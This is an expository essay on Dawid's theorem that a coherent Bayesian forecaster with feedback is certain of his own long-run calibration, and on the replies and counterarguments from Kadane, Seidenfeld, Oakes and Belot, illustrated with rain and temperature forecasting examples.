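Each point on the ordinary calibration curve corresponds to a selection rule. The rule for the point at 30 percent selects every day whose forecast is between, say, 0.28 and 0.32. This rule is legitimate because the forecaster knows his own forecast before the weather arrives. The average forecast on the selected days must lie in the same range, so if there are infinitely many such days, he is certain that the frequency of rain on them will end up within that range or arbitrarily close to it. Dawid adds that if the range narrows toward 0.3 as the record grows, the frequency must converge to 0.3.

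The event can also change from day to day. Dawid considers a forecaster in Denver who gives a 75 percent credible interval for each day's maximum temperature, meaning a range he thinks has a 75 percent chance of containing it. Tomorrow's might be 63 to 67 degrees Fahrenheit, and the next day's might be wider if the weather is unsettled. Each day's event is that the temperature falls inside that day's interval, and its forecast probability is always 0.75. As with Pratt's medians, he must regard these events as independent tosses of a coin, here one that lands heads 75 percent of the time. He is certain that three quarters of his intervals will contain the temperature in the long run, and that the same is true of those he gives on Sundays or after a miss. The theorem also covers forecasts of the temperature itself, as long as there is a fixed limit on their variance. He must then be certain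 that his average error, in degrees, will go to zero.

Other selection rules test for faults that the calibration curve doesn't show. Suppose that in some town it rains on 80 percent of days after a wet day and on 20 percent of days after a dry one, so half of all days are wet. The forecaster who starts with every rate equally likely treats the days as independent, so his forecasts settle at 0.5 and his ordinary calibration curve becomes perfect. But on days after rain he forecasts 0.5 and it rains 80 percent of the time. The selection rule in the table above would reveal this subset bias. By his own probabilities, he was as certain of passing that test as of passing the ordinary one.

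### What a selection rule may not use

Selecting days by their outcome can make any forecaster appear miscalibrated. If we select only dry days, every error is −f, so the errors don't have the expected value of zero that the first step of the proof requires.

Rules that use the outcome indirectly have the same defect. Examples are picking the days on which people carried wet umbrellas home, or looking through a finished year and picking the month in which the forecasts did worst.

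The rule must also use only what the forecaster himself knew. In the windy town, the theorem implies that a forecaster who checks the wind and thinks it irrelevant must be certain of calibration on west-wind days, but a forecaster without a weather vane need not be, because he can't tell which days those are.

The forecaster cannot be certain of passing every test at once, however. He gives probability zero to failing even one test on a list, including an infinite list. But the possible sets of dates are too numerous to list, and whatever the weather, one of them consists of exactly the wet days. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that in later work he wanted a broad class of tests that was still countable, meaning small enough to list, because "uncountable doesn't work." He settled on the rules that a computer could carry out.

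### Forecasts without feedback

The theorem can fail if the forecaster does not learn the outcomes. Suppose he has a coin that he knows has either two heads or two tails, and he thinks the two equally likely. He must give a probability of heads for each of 100 tosses before he sees any of them. His only coherent answer is 0.5 every time. The frequency of heads will be either 0 or 1, so he is certain to be miscalibrated by 0.5. If he sees each toss before forecasting the next, he says 0.5 for the first toss and then correctly says 0 or 1 for all the rest.

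The newcomer would face the same problem if he had to make all of next year's forecasts on December 31. He would forecast 0.4 for every day, although he is practically certain that it will rain on either about 20 percent or about 60 percent of the days.

*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that, without feedback, a coherent person expects to be calibrated on an exchangeable set of events if and only if he regards the events as independent. Events are exchangeable for him if he thinks their order makes no difference, so that every pattern with the same number of wet days has the same probability. De Finetti showed that someone who holds this view of an endless series of events thinks of them as independent tosses of a coin whose chance of heads he may not know. The frequency will settle at the coin's actual chance, but his forecast is the average of the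 chances he thinks possible. He can be certain that his forecast will match the frequency only if he is certain of the chance, and in that case the tosses are independent for him.

A coherent forecaster's expected frequency equals his forecast even without feedback. If a coin has either two heads or two tails and he thinks these equally likely, his expected frequency of heads is 0.5, the average of 0 and 1. He is sure that his record will be far from the diagonal, but he doesn't know on which side. He therefore needs only coherence to expect calibration on average, but to expect it with probability one he also needs feedback or independence.

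This matters for experiments in which people answer a list of general knowledge questions and learn the answers only at the end, if at all. Many such experiments found overconfidence, but Kadane and Lichtenstein note that none had checked whether the subjects regarded the questions as independent. They suspect that the findings are sound anyway. One reason to agree is that a coherent person's doubts about his own calibration give him no reason to expect overconfidence rather than underconfidence, while these studies found errors mainly in one direction.

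Independence is a demanding condition, even for questions that seem unrelated. J. M. Harrison argued in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977) that anyone unsure of his own calibration will never regard two events as independent. Suppose someone states medians for the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, two of the quantities that Dawid mentions in discussing Harrison. He suspects that his medians tend to be off in one direction, and thinks it equally likely that 80 percent of true values exceed them or that only 20 percent do. When he learns that the tower is taller than his median, he raises his probability that mercury's freezing point is above his median from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two facts are connected only because the same person guessed both. If he had learned the tower's height before stating his median for mercury,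 he would have adjusted that median, and the probability would have been 0.5 again, as in Pratt's result.

Late feedback is less harmful than none. Suppose someone forecasts rain a week ahead, making each Monday's forecast on the previous Monday evening. He already knows that day's weather, so the theorem applies to his Monday forecasts on their own, and likewise to his forecasts for every other day of the week. He is still certain of long-run calibration. But at any time he has seven forecasts whose outcomes he does not yet know, and their errors may be correlated. The variance of the gap can then be up to seven times as large, and it can't be calculated from the forecasts alone. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that with week-ahead forecasts, things start to depend on assumptions about the underlying model, and that he didn't know what to do with the problem.

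Forgetting has the same effect as missing feedback. If the man with the two-sided coin forgets each toss before the next, he will say 0.5 forever. Kadane noted in his comment on Dawid's paper that the assumption that B_i always includes B_(i−1) is easy to write down but requires a perfect memory. The forecaster must also have decided in advance how he would respond to any future data or new meteorological theory, which Kadane thought "beyond human possibility."

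### Countable additivity

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out in 1985 that the theorem also depends on countable additivity. Coherence guarantees the addition law for any finite number of mutually exclusive events, and countable additivity extends it to infinite lists of them. This rules out, for example, a lottery in which every whole number has the same chance of winning. The chances must add up to one, but they would add up to zero if each were zero and to infinity if each were positive.

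The betting argument for coherence does not establish countable additivity, because it uses only finite collections of bets. De Finetti did not regard countable additivity as a requirement, and thought one could reasonably believe in a fair lottery over the positive integers, which countable additivity rules out.

Without countable additivity, a coherent forecaster can be certain that he will be miscalibrated, even with feedback. Suppose he is certain that someone will eventually replace a fair coin with a two-headed one, and he considers every toss equally likely to be the one at which this happens. He then gives probability zero to a replacement at any particular toss, and so also to a replacement within the first million tosses. He therefore forecasts 0.5 for every toss, even after a long run of heads. But he is certain that every toss after the replacement will land heads, so the frequency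 of heads will approach 1.

Dawid acknowledged that he had assumed countable additivity, and believed that dropping it would not change his general conclusion "if suitably interpreted." For records of a fixed length he was right. The variance calculation for 10,000 tosses involves only a finite number of possible outcomes, so finite additivity is enough, and even the man who expects the switch gives a probability of at most 1 percent to a gap of more than 5 points after 10,000 tosses. But he is no longer certain of being calibrated over the infinite sequence. That matters less in practice, since nobody has an infinite record, but it means that Dawid's theorem as stated does not follow from coherence in de Finetti's sense alone.

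### The forecaster's probabilities and the weather

Every probability in the theorem comes from Π. The forecaster "expects" calibration in the sense that it has probability one under his initial prior (Oakes 1985, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*). The actual weather may follow a different law, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee calibration. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013), in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*, say that people with "coherent, but misinformed beliefs" can be miscalibrated.

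Some writers would avoid the conflict by defining calibration differently. *The calibration question (1984)* argues that long-run frequency is irrelevant to evaluating any event's probability. It treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, and under its definition every coherent opinion is well calibrated. But that definition doesn't help someone who wants to know whether it will rain as often as the forecaster says.

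The proof relies on the newcomer's belief that his forecast errors average zero. In his town it rains on 80 percent of days, so once his forecast has settled at 0.6, the errors actually average 0.2. The gambler's weighted total, which the newcomer is certain will settle down, then grows without bound, like 0.2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). A gambler who buys one ticket from him every day at 60 cents will be about $20 ahead after 100 days, whereas the newcomer expected the gambler to break even, give or take about $5.

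## Why a Bayesian cannot detect bias from within

By the newcomer's own reckoning, the gambler who is $20 ahead after 100 days has had extraordinary luck. Anyone else would conclude that the newcomer's forecasts are too low. The newcomer cannot reach that conclusion and stay coherent, and Dawid counted this against the theory of coherence. His argument runs as follows:

1. The forecaster is coherent, and he conditions on each outcome before he makes the next forecast.
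2. He therefore gives probability zero to being miscalibrated in the long run.
3. Long-run miscalibration is a real possibility for him, as it is for any actual forecaster.
4. Nobody should give probability zero to an event that he regards as a real possibility.
5. So coherence prevents the forecaster from taking a reasonable view of himself.

Dawid's theorem shows that a coherent forecaster must assign probability zero to being miscalibrated. Dawid argued from experience that miscalibration is nevertheless a real possibility. Probability forecasts are rarely well calibrated, as far as anyone can judge from finite records, and no realistic forecaster has complete faith in his own calibration. The remaining premise is Cromwell's rule, which says not to assign probability zero to anything that is possible.

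### Cromwell's rule

The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley named the rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken." The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the data, so a prior of zero gives a posterior of zero. The newcomer gave zero probability to the hypothesis that it rains in the town on 80 percent of days, and that probability would stay at zero even after 8,000 wet days in 10,000.

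Coherence alone does not require the rule. Someone who gives probability zero to snow in July should be willing to give away a ticket that pays a dollar if it snows. He can't gain from this and might lose a dollar, but the loss isn't certain, so he is still coherent. In 1955 Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed strict coherence, which also forbids bets that can lose and can never win. It requires every possible event to have a positive probability.

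That standard is too strict when the possibilities form a continuum. A dart must hit some exact point on the board, but nearly every point must have probability zero. At most ten points can each have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can each have a probability of a hundredth or more, and so on. We could therefore list all the points with positive probability, but a board has too many points to list.

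Dawid therefore dropped the requirement of a positive probability for events that are logically possible but that everyone can safely ignore, such as the dart's hitting a point chosen beforehand. He kept it for all other possible events, and found this version "compelling." His argument then depends on miscalibration being an event that a forecaster can't ignore. That is easy to accept, because badly calibrated forecasters are common, whereas nobody has ever seen a dart hit a point specified to infinitely many decimal places.

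### Eight hundred warm days

Suppose a forecaster believes that the daily maximum temperatures in his town are independent draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees Celsius and a standard deviation of 5, and has no doubt about either number. His median is 20 degrees every day. The mean is really 24.2 degrees, so about 80 percent of days are warmer than his median. After 1,000 days, 800 have been warmer. He had given a probability of about one in 10⁸⁵ to 800 or more warmer days.

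His next median is 20 degrees again. Under his distribution, tomorrow's temperature is independent of the temperatures so far, so he can only attribute the record to luck. If he had allowed for even a degree or so of uncertainty about the mean, he would typically have closed four fifths of the gap within 100 days.

A forecaster with more flexible beliefs is much less likely to get such a record, but if he does, he is in the same position. By Pratt's result, he regards the highs and lows as tosses of a fair coin, so even after 800 highs he thinks the next day is equally likely to be high or low. He may learn a lot from the temperatures themselves and raise his median by several degrees, but he will think the new median just as likely to be too high as too low, whatever happened to the last thousand. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024), a paper on teaching models to recognize what they don't know,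 describes the general situation similarly. A coherent Bayesian can treat miscalibration as evidence about the sequence he is predicting, but it can never convince him to change his method of inference.

### Why he cannot recalibrate

The natural response to a bad calibration curve is recalibration, which means replacing stated probabilities with the frequencies that followed them. If it has rained on 80 percent of the days for which the newcomer said 0.6, he could say 0.8 whenever he would otherwise say 0.6. In the 1970s several writers, including Harrison, tried to justify this on Bayesian grounds. They treated all the events to which a forecaster gives 0.6 as exchangeable, so that how often past ones occurred is evidence about the next.

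Dawid objected that the forecaster would then be giving two probabilities, 0.6 and 0.8, to the same event. This is harmless if they rest on different information, as when someone answers 100 quiz questions, sees the marks for the first 50, and then revises his probabilities for the other 50. But a forecaster with feedback already had his whole record when he arrived at 0.6. If 0.6 is his probability given everything he knows, he has no further information that could move it to 0.8. The justification from exchangeability fails because the events to which he gives 0.6 with feedback are, by his own probabilities, independent with a known probability, so past frequencies carry no information about the next one.

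Bets make the inconsistency concrete. The philosopher David Lewis devised a scheme that works against anyone who plans to depart from Bayes' rule in a known way. Suppose the forecaster who states medians plans to recalibrate if at least 80 of the first 100 days are high. On the first evening, a gambler makes two deals with him:

- The gambler buys, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if day 101 is warmer than the median that the forecaster's distribution Π gives for it. The sale is off unless at least 80 of the first 100 days are high. The forecaster thinks this fair, since Π gives that event a probability of one half after any record.
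- The gambler sells him a ticket that pays 10 cents if at least 80 of the first 100 days are high. Under Π the probability of this is one in 1.8 billion, so the fair price is less than a hundred-millionth of a cent.

If the lopsided record occurs, the forecaster recalibrates, values the first ticket at 80 cents and buys it back at that price. He loses 30 cents on it and collects 10 cents from the second. If the record doesn't occur, he loses the price of the second ticket. He loses either way, so his plan is incoherent.

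In the likely case the loss is far too small to pay, and the gambler can arrange it only if he knows about the plan in advance. The scheme proves that the forecaster's plan conflicts with the distribution he started with, but not that 0.5 is a better forecast than 0.8 for day 101. Most people who had watched the first 100 days would rather bet at 0.8.

Recalibration may also leave other faults uncorrected. In the town where wet days tend to follow wet days, the forecaster who treats the days as independent already has a perfect ordinary calibration curve, so correcting by it changes nothing, and his forecasts for days after rain stay far too low. Dawid notes more generally that a good calibration curve achieved by recalibration does not guarantee success under other selection rules.

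### A correction that changes nothing

Kadane and Fischhoff prove a related result that needs neither feedback nor a record. They consider a rule f that replaces each of a person's probabilities p with a corrected number f(p), and make four assumptions:

- The corrected number depends only on p, and not on which event p belongs to.
- The original probabilities are coherent.
- The corrected probabilities are coherent.
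- For every whole number n, the person can divide the possibilities into n mutually exclusive events that he considers equally likely.

Anyone with a continuous distribution for some quantity, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature, meets the last condition, because they can divide its range into n intervals of equal probability.

Each slice then has probability 1/n, which the rule changes to f(1/n). The temperature must fall in exactly one slice, so the corrected probabilities have to add up to one. This means that n × f(1/n) = 1, and therefore f(1/n) = 1/n. An event that consists of k slices has original probability k/n, and its corrected probability f(k/n) has to equal the sum for its slices, which is k × f(1/n) = k/n. The rule therefore leaves every fraction unchanged. Kadane and Fischhoff stop at fractions, but the result extends to the other numbers between 0 and 1. An event can't become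 less probable than another event that it contains, so f never decreases. Every number between 0 and 1 has fractions as close to it as we like on both sides, so the only possible rule is f(p) = p.

The result rules out corrections that look sensible. Suppose that events to which an overconfident person gives a probability of 0.9 happen 80 percent of the time, and those to which he gives 0.1 happen 20 percent of the time. For a single yes-or-no question, we could change 0.9 to 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.2, and the two probabilities would still add up to one. But if he divides tomorrow's temperature into ten ranges and gives each a probability of 0.1, the same rule changes each to 0.2, and the probabilities add up to two.

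The result doesn't rule out corrections that depend on which event is being forecast. A forecaster who predicts rain too often can lower 0.8 to 0.7 for rain and raise 0.2 to 0.3 for no rain, as long as he doesn't also lower 0.8 to 0.7 when it is his probability of a dry day. Another forecaster might state ranges that are too narrow, so that fewer than half of the true values fall inside the ranges he gives a probability of 0.5. He needs to lower his probability for the inside of the range and raise it for the outside, although both started at 0.5.

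The newcomer could therefore raise all his forecasts of rain without violating this theorem. Dawid's argument rules this out, because the newcomer's forecasts already take account of his record. Kadane and Fischhoff's result applies to passing all of a person's probabilities through a single curve. They infer that if such a correction is needed, the original numbers were not coherent probabilities. Many people's stated probabilities aren't coherent, so this leaves some room for recalibration in practice.

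### What a finite record can contradict

Kadane accepted the theorem in his comment on Dawid's paper but disputed Dawid's interpretation of it. Kadane did not find it unreasonable to be sure of one's calibration in the long run. He took the theorem to mean that in the infinitely far future he expects to have learned everything there is to know about the next day's rain, "down to an irreducible stochastic nub." He also asked what finite record should persuade him that he was miscalibrated, since "no finite initial sequence constrains a limit in any way." The forecaster with 800 warm days in 1,000 might see the next 999,000 days split evenly, which would bring the frequency of warm days to 50.03 percent.

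He is right that nobody will ever observe the event to which the theorem gives probability zero. *Logic of subjective probability* (2023) judges a forecaster by how much a gambler can win from him. In one version of its test, the forecaster is discredited only if the winnings grow without limit over infinite time, and the paper concedes that this version is of no use in practice. Dawid did not insist on infinity. When Vovk pointed out that a later criterion of Dawid's also required a probability of exactly one, Dawid called it "completely unachievable" and told Vovk and Shafer, "I really didn't mean probability one."

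The argument can do without the infinite sequence. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, applies to every coherent forecaster with feedback. By his own probabilities, the chance that his average forecast over n days misses the actual frequency by t or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nt²).

For a gap of 30 percentage points over 1,000 days, this probability is less than one in 10⁷⁷. It isn't zero, so he obeys the letter of Cromwell's rule. But whatever his prior, he cannot coherently assign one chance in a thousand to his forecasts over the next 1,000 days being 30 points too low on average. Kadane's point about limits doesn't remove this conflict between coherence and a modest view of oneself.

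Kadane's other objection built on his point that nobody can state a complete distribution. He asked why a forecaster who had decided beforehand how to respond to every possible record should change anything when one of those records turns up. He and Lichtenstein had written in the same year that efforts to train probability assessors of any kind to be calibrated may be misplaced.

Kadane's objection is a good reply for a forecaster who has really thought about every record. If he had considered 800 warm days in 1,000 and judged that it would be a fluke, he would learn nothing new from seeing it. But the newcomer wrote down two climates only because two came to mind, and he didn't ask himself what he would think after 80 wet days in 100. His distribution implies an answer, but he never chose it and may well reject it when he sees it. The objection therefore works for an ideal forecaster, but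 accepting it means giving up the premise that real forecasters have a distribution this well considered. For them, a bad record is a useful sign that the distribution they wrote down does not express what they would believe on reflection.

### Luck or ignorance

A subjectivist can also accept that he was unlucky. *The calibration question* allows this reply, but only if he balances his sense of bad luck against a sense that his knowledge was inadequate.

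Bayes' rule can do this balancing. In the example of the warm days, a rate of 0.8 makes the actual pattern of highs and lows more than 10⁸³ times as probable as a rate of 0.5 does. Someone who had given even one chance in a billion to being wrong in this way would now be practically certain of it. But the forecaster's distribution treats the highs and lows as tosses of a fair coin and contains no other hypothesis about them. He therefore gives ignorance zero probability and must attribute the pattern to luck. The advice can help him only if he considers hypotheses outside his distribution or if he included the doubt from the start.

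Seidenfeld concluded instead that if every coherent forecaster with feedback is sure of his own long-run calibration, then long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another. The newcomer considers only rates of 0.2 and 0.6, while Dawid's forecaster thinks every rate equally likely. Each is sure that he will be calibrated. The newcomer is sure that Dawid's forecaster will be calibrated too, because that forecaster's probabilities approach the observed frequency whatever it is. He still prefers his own forecasts, since he expects them to reach the right rate sooner. Dawid's forecaster gives probability zero to a rate of exactly 0.2 or 0.6, so he is sure that the newcomer will be miscalibrated.

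Seidenfeld is right that a forecaster's confidence in his own calibration doesn't count in his favor, since every coherent forecaster has it. Actual records can still distinguish the two forecasters. In the town where it rains on 80 percent of days, Dawid's forecaster settles at 0.8 and the newcomer at 0.6. This difference is some reason to care about the record, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with Cromwell's rule.

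### Putting the doubt into the prior

Vovk and Shafer asked whether Lindley had any answer to the problem of a wrong Bayesian model besides Cromwell's rule, and Dawid couldn't recall one. But Cromwell's rule is a strong answer, because a forecaster who suspects that he is biased can give the suspicion a probability and then use Bayes' rule to test it.

Suppose his weather model produces a median temperature every evening. He assigns 99 percent probability to the hypothesis that each day has a 0.5 chance of being warmer than the model's median, and 1 percent to the hypothesis that the chance is 0.8. Under either hypothesis he treats the days as independent. On the first evening, his probability of a day warmer than the median is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.503.

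Then 24 of the first 30 days are high. The second hypothesis makes this record (0.8/0.5)²⁴ × (0.2/0.5)⁶ ≈ 325 times as probable as the first does. Multiplying by the prior odds of 1 to 99 gives odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of 77 percent, that the model's medians are too low. His forecast for the next day is 0.23 × 0.5 + 0.77 × 0.8 ≈ 0.73. If highs keep coming at the same rate, his beliefs develop like this:

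| High days so far | Probability that the rate is 0.8 | Forecast for the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 0 | 1% | 0.503 |
| 8 of 10 | 6% | 0.52 |
| 16 of 20 | 32% | 0.60 |
| 24 of 30 | 77% | 0.73 |
| 32 of 40 | 96% | 0.79 |
| 40 of 50 | 99% | 0.80 |

He has discovered that his model is biased, and he has done it by Bayes' rule alone, with no need to recalibrate.

But he has only found a bias that he had allowed for. Suppose instead that 60 percent of days are warmer than the model's median, a rate between his two hypotheses. Bayes' rule favors whichever hypothesis predicts the record better. Below about 66 percent that is 0.5, so after 600 high days in 1,000 he gives less than one chance in 10³⁸ to the hypothesis of bias. He is now much surer of his model than when he started, although it is still wrong.

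He could guard against this by spreading the 1 percent evenly over all rates between 0 and 1. After 600 high days in 1,000, he would then be practically certain of a bias and would forecast 0.60. But he would be slower to find any particular bias. After 24 high days in 30, he would give the hypothesis of bias a probability of 37 percent instead of 77 percent, and would forecast 0.60 instead of 0.73. The even spread also covers only constant biases. If 80 percent of days are high in summer and 20 percent in winter, then after some years he will forecast about 0.5 all year round. He could add a hypothesis about seasons, and another about wind, but he has to think of each one or find a prior broad enough to include it.

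The theorem applies again whatever he adds. His two hypotheses and their weights form a single coherent distribution, which produces the forecasts in the table. On the first evening he was already certain that these forecasts, which take his doubt about the model's medians into account, would be calibrated in the long run.

A Bayesian forecaster also can't believe that his announced forecasts might stay 10 points too low forever. Suppose he gave this a 1 percent chance. If the forecasts did stay too low, the growing record would eventually make it obvious to him, and Bayes' rule would raise his forecasts until he no longer thought them too low. They would then not stay too low forever, so the probability must be zero. Adding doubts about his doubts would only produce another distribution to which the same argument applies.

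This reply therefore makes the forecaster's certainty that he is calibrated more reasonable, but doesn't remove it. Dawid notes that if the data come from one of the models a prior covers, then under weak conditions the forecasts will be calibrated. So the forecaster's confidence in his calibration is as justified as his confidence that his prior covers the true model. Oakes proved that no prior gives calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of outcomes, so however many models he includes, some pattern of weather would leave him miscalibrated.

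### Holding a distribution tentatively

Dawid saw no dilemma for a computer program that gives probabilities of diagnoses. Its makers tune it on past patients, use it on new ones while it seems to be working, and change or discard it if its probabilities clash with what happens to the patients. Nobody considered it infallible, so nobody minds that its probabilities imply perfect long-run calibration. Dawid concluded that a person should treat his own distribution just as tentatively. If it gives probability zero to an event he can't ignore, and that event happens, he must modify or replace the distribution, even though doing so is incoherent.

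In practice, this means watching for events that the forecaster considers very unlikely, such as very poor calibration over a long record. The forecaster who split his probability between rates of 0.5 and 0.8 could decide on the first evening to give up his distribution if his average forecast over the first 2,000 days differs from the actual frequency by more than 5 points. He gives this a probability of less than one in 10,000. If the true rate is 0.6, his forecasts will settle near 0.5, the gap will be close to 10 points, and he will almost certainly discover the bias that his prior did not allow for.

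The forecaster should choose the test beforehand, because every sequence of 2,000 highs and lows is extremely improbable, and if he looks for something surprising afterwards he will always find it. Dawid acknowledged that this procedure resembles classical hypothesis testing, which most Bayesians reject, and that he could see no clear logical principles to govern its details. The statistician George Box had described science in a similar way in 1980, as a succession of Bayesian models, each kept until the data contradict it.

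Dawid admitted that the proposal doesn't guarantee the incoherent forecaster will do better than a coherent one, in calibration or anything else. A failed test shows that something is wrong with his distribution but not what to put in its place. Planning ahead doesn't solve this. If he decides on the first evening exactly which forecasts he will make after a failed test, the old forecasts and the replacements together form a new coherent distribution, and he is certain that it is calibrated. To hold a distribution tentatively, he has to leave some of his future responses undecided, which Kadane thought unavoidable anyway.

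Dawid later kept this conclusion but put it in a different framework. In *Probability, Causality and the Empirical World* (2004), he separated an "intellectual" universe of theories from the physical universe of observations, and placed probability entirely in the first. Giving an event probability one then commits a person to believing it will happen, but that belief may be "quite out of touch with reality." To connect the two universes, Dawid borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory must make predictions that observation could refute. A set of probabilities is refuted if it gives probability one to an event specified in advance and that event fails to happen. Dawid wrote that every theory may eventually fail, and that passing a test does not prove a theory true. He would judge any probability model, including a person's own beliefs, "always purely tentatively."

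On this view, a forecaster's certainty that he will be calibrated is the prediction by which others can test him. In 1982 it had looked like an irrational conclusion that coherence forced on him. Cromwell's rule matters less here, because a person can work out what a theory predicts without believing that the theory is infallible. But the probabilities then no longer represent everything the forecaster believes, since he also believes that they may be wrong and has no probability for that.

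Dawid did not think he was abandoning subjective probability. In his lecture *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity* (2018), he stressed that "subjective" does not mean "anything goes" and that a person's description of the world should aim to be a good one. He pointed out that de Finetti himself thought one forecaster could be better than another and wanted to score forecasts against what happened. But Dawid knew that few Bayesians shared his interest in testing their own probabilities. When Vovk suggested that anyone who revises a model after a surprising result is relying on a principle from outside Bayesian statistics, Dawid agreed and described himself as "a very untypical Bayesian."

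## Whether certainty of one's own calibration is justified

If some prior produced calibrated forecasts whatever the weather did, a forecaster with that prior would be right to be certain of his calibration, and Dawid would have had no conflict to resolve. In 1982 Dawid thought the existence of such a prior "doubtful although not impossible." In 1985 Oakes proved that none exists.

### Oakes's proof

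Oakes makes the chance of rain depend on the forecast in such a way that the forecast is always wrong. If the forecaster announces x, it rains with probability f(x), where

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2

f(x) = 1 − x if x is more than 1/2.

Suppose the probability of rain is a function f of the forecast x, and f(x) never equals x. For example, rain has a probability of 0.8 after a forecast of 0.3, 0.1 after a forecast of 0.9, and 1 after a forecast of 0.5. On the days when the forecaster says 0.3, rain behaves like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. If he says 0.3 infinitely often, the frequency of rain on those days therefore approaches 0.8. Likewise, the frequency approaches f(x) for every other value x that he announces infinitely often. This holds whatever his prior is, because the probability of rain is defined in terms of his own forecasts.

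The proof assumes that some forecast value recurs infinitely often, but a forecaster can avoid repeating any value, for example by announcing 0.5 + 1/(n + 2) on day n. Under Oakes's law the chance of rain on day n is then 0.5 − 1/(n + 2), so his average forecast and the frequency of rain both approach one half. The proof can be repaired by changing the law so that the chance of rain is x + 1/2 when the forecast x is below one half and x − 1/2 otherwise. The chance is then 50 percentage points above every forecast below one half and 50 points below every other forecast. At least one of these two groups of days is infinite, and the forecaster is miscalibrated on it.

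### Rain whenever the forecast is low

Chance isn't needed at all. In the version that Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, describes, an adversary controls the weather, reads each forecast, and sends rain (snow, in his telling) exactly when the forecast is below one half. Here are the first ten days for Dawid's forecaster, who announces (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r wet days out of n:

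| Day | Forecast | Weather | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | dry | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | wet | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | dry | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | wet | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.50 | dry | −0.50 |
| 6 | 0.43 | wet | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.50 | dry | −0.50 |
| 8 | 0.44 | wet | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.50 | dry | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.45 | wet | 0.55 |

The forecaster gave a 0.5 chance of rain on five days, and it rained on none of them. On the other five days his forecasts averaged 0.41, and it rained every time. Overall, his average forecast was 0.46 and it rained half the time, so anyone who looked only at these totals would find little wrong. Belot's test separates the two groups. He calls a forecaster high-low calibrated if the average error goes to zero both on days with forecasts of at least one half and on days with lower forecasts. Both selection rules are legitimate because they use only the forecast.

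The alternation in the table continues forever, and this forecaster's rule would fail on it even if nobody had read his forecasts. The adversary is only a way to use a forecaster's rule to find a sequence of weather on which that rule fails, and here the sequence is an easily noticed pattern.

The forecaster might therefore add the pattern "dry, wet, dry, wet" to his prior with a probability of 1 percent. His first forecast falls to 0.495 and the adversary sends rain, which refutes the new hypothesis because the pattern starts with a dry day. The weather over the first six days is wet, dry, dry, wet, dry, wet, and it keeps alternating after that. His prior did not include this sequence. Any other addition would also change his forecasts, and the adversary's sequence would change in response. Forecasters who randomize their forecasts can escape some variants of this game, but a forecaster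 with a single prior cannot.

None of this would shake his confidence. On every day of the game, he gave the weather that occurred a probability of at most one half. His probability for the weather of the first 100 days is therefore less than one in 10³⁰, and for the whole infinite sequence it is zero. That alone is unremarkable, because someone who believes a coin is fair also gives probability zero to every single infinite sequence of tosses. But by Dawid's theorem, the forecaster also gives probability zero to the whole set of sequences that defeat him.

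### How many sequences defeat a forecaster

Mark Schervish showed in a comment on Oakes's paper that every forecaster is miscalibrated on uncountably many sequences of outcomes. An adversary who picks outcomes to make the forecaster fail can let someone else pick them on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Those days are too rare to affect the averages, so the forecaster still fails, but the outcomes on them can be chosen in uncountably many ways. Schervish also found uncountably many sequences on which every forecasting rule that a computer could carry out fails. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability."

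Dawid replied that the sequences on which every computable forecaster is miscalibrated can be very numerous and still sparse. Each computable Bayesian is miscalibrated on all of them, so by Dawid's theorem that Bayesian gives the whole collection probability zero. All computable Bayesians therefore agree that these sequences are negligible, however much their forecasts differ.

Belot wanted a measure of size that did not come from anyone's prior, so he took one from topology. A set of weather sequences is nowhere dense if every finite record can be extended to a longer one that no sequence in the set begins with. The sequences that stay dry from day 100 onward form such a set, since any record can be extended to include a wet day after day 100. A set is meager if it is the union of a finite or infinite list of nowhere dense sets. The sequences that eventually become dry forever form a meager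 set, because it combines the sequences dry from day 1 onward, those dry from day 2 onward, and so on. Topologists call a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meager set.

Belot proved that miscalibration is typical in this sense for every forecaster. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending a single infinite weather sequence, each adding as many days as they like. Player 1 wins if the forecaster is calibrated on the resulting sequence, and Player 2 wins otherwise. A 1957 theorem of John Oxtoby implies that the calibrated sequences are meager exactly when Player 2 can always win.

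Player 2 can prevent the forecaster from being calibrated in the long run. Suppose Player 1 has spent a million days making the forecaster perfectly calibrated. Player 2 then sends rain whenever the forecast is below one half and a dry day otherwise. Each of her days adds an error of at least 50 percentage points, with forecasts too low in the low group and too high in the high group. Within about another million days, the average error in one of the groups must reach 25 percentage points, and she ends her turn there. Player 1 can then restore calibration, but Player 2 can do the same thing on her next turn. In the finished sequence, the average error returns to 25 points infinitely often in at least one group, so it never settles at zero.

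The computable forecasting rules can be listed, and each is calibrated only on a meager set of sequences. The union of these sets is also meager, so on a typical sequence, meaning one outside that union, every computable rule is miscalibrated. This includes the Bayesian rules, each of which assigns probability one to its own calibration.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, charges Bayesians with a form of orgulity, an old word for pride. Most of the paper is about convergence to the truth rather than calibration. A forecaster converges to the truth about a hypothesis if his probability for it approaches one when it is true and zero when it is false. Joseph Doob proved in 1953 that a Bayesian with a countably additive prior is also certain that he will converge to the truth about any hypothesis that the complete infinite record would settle.

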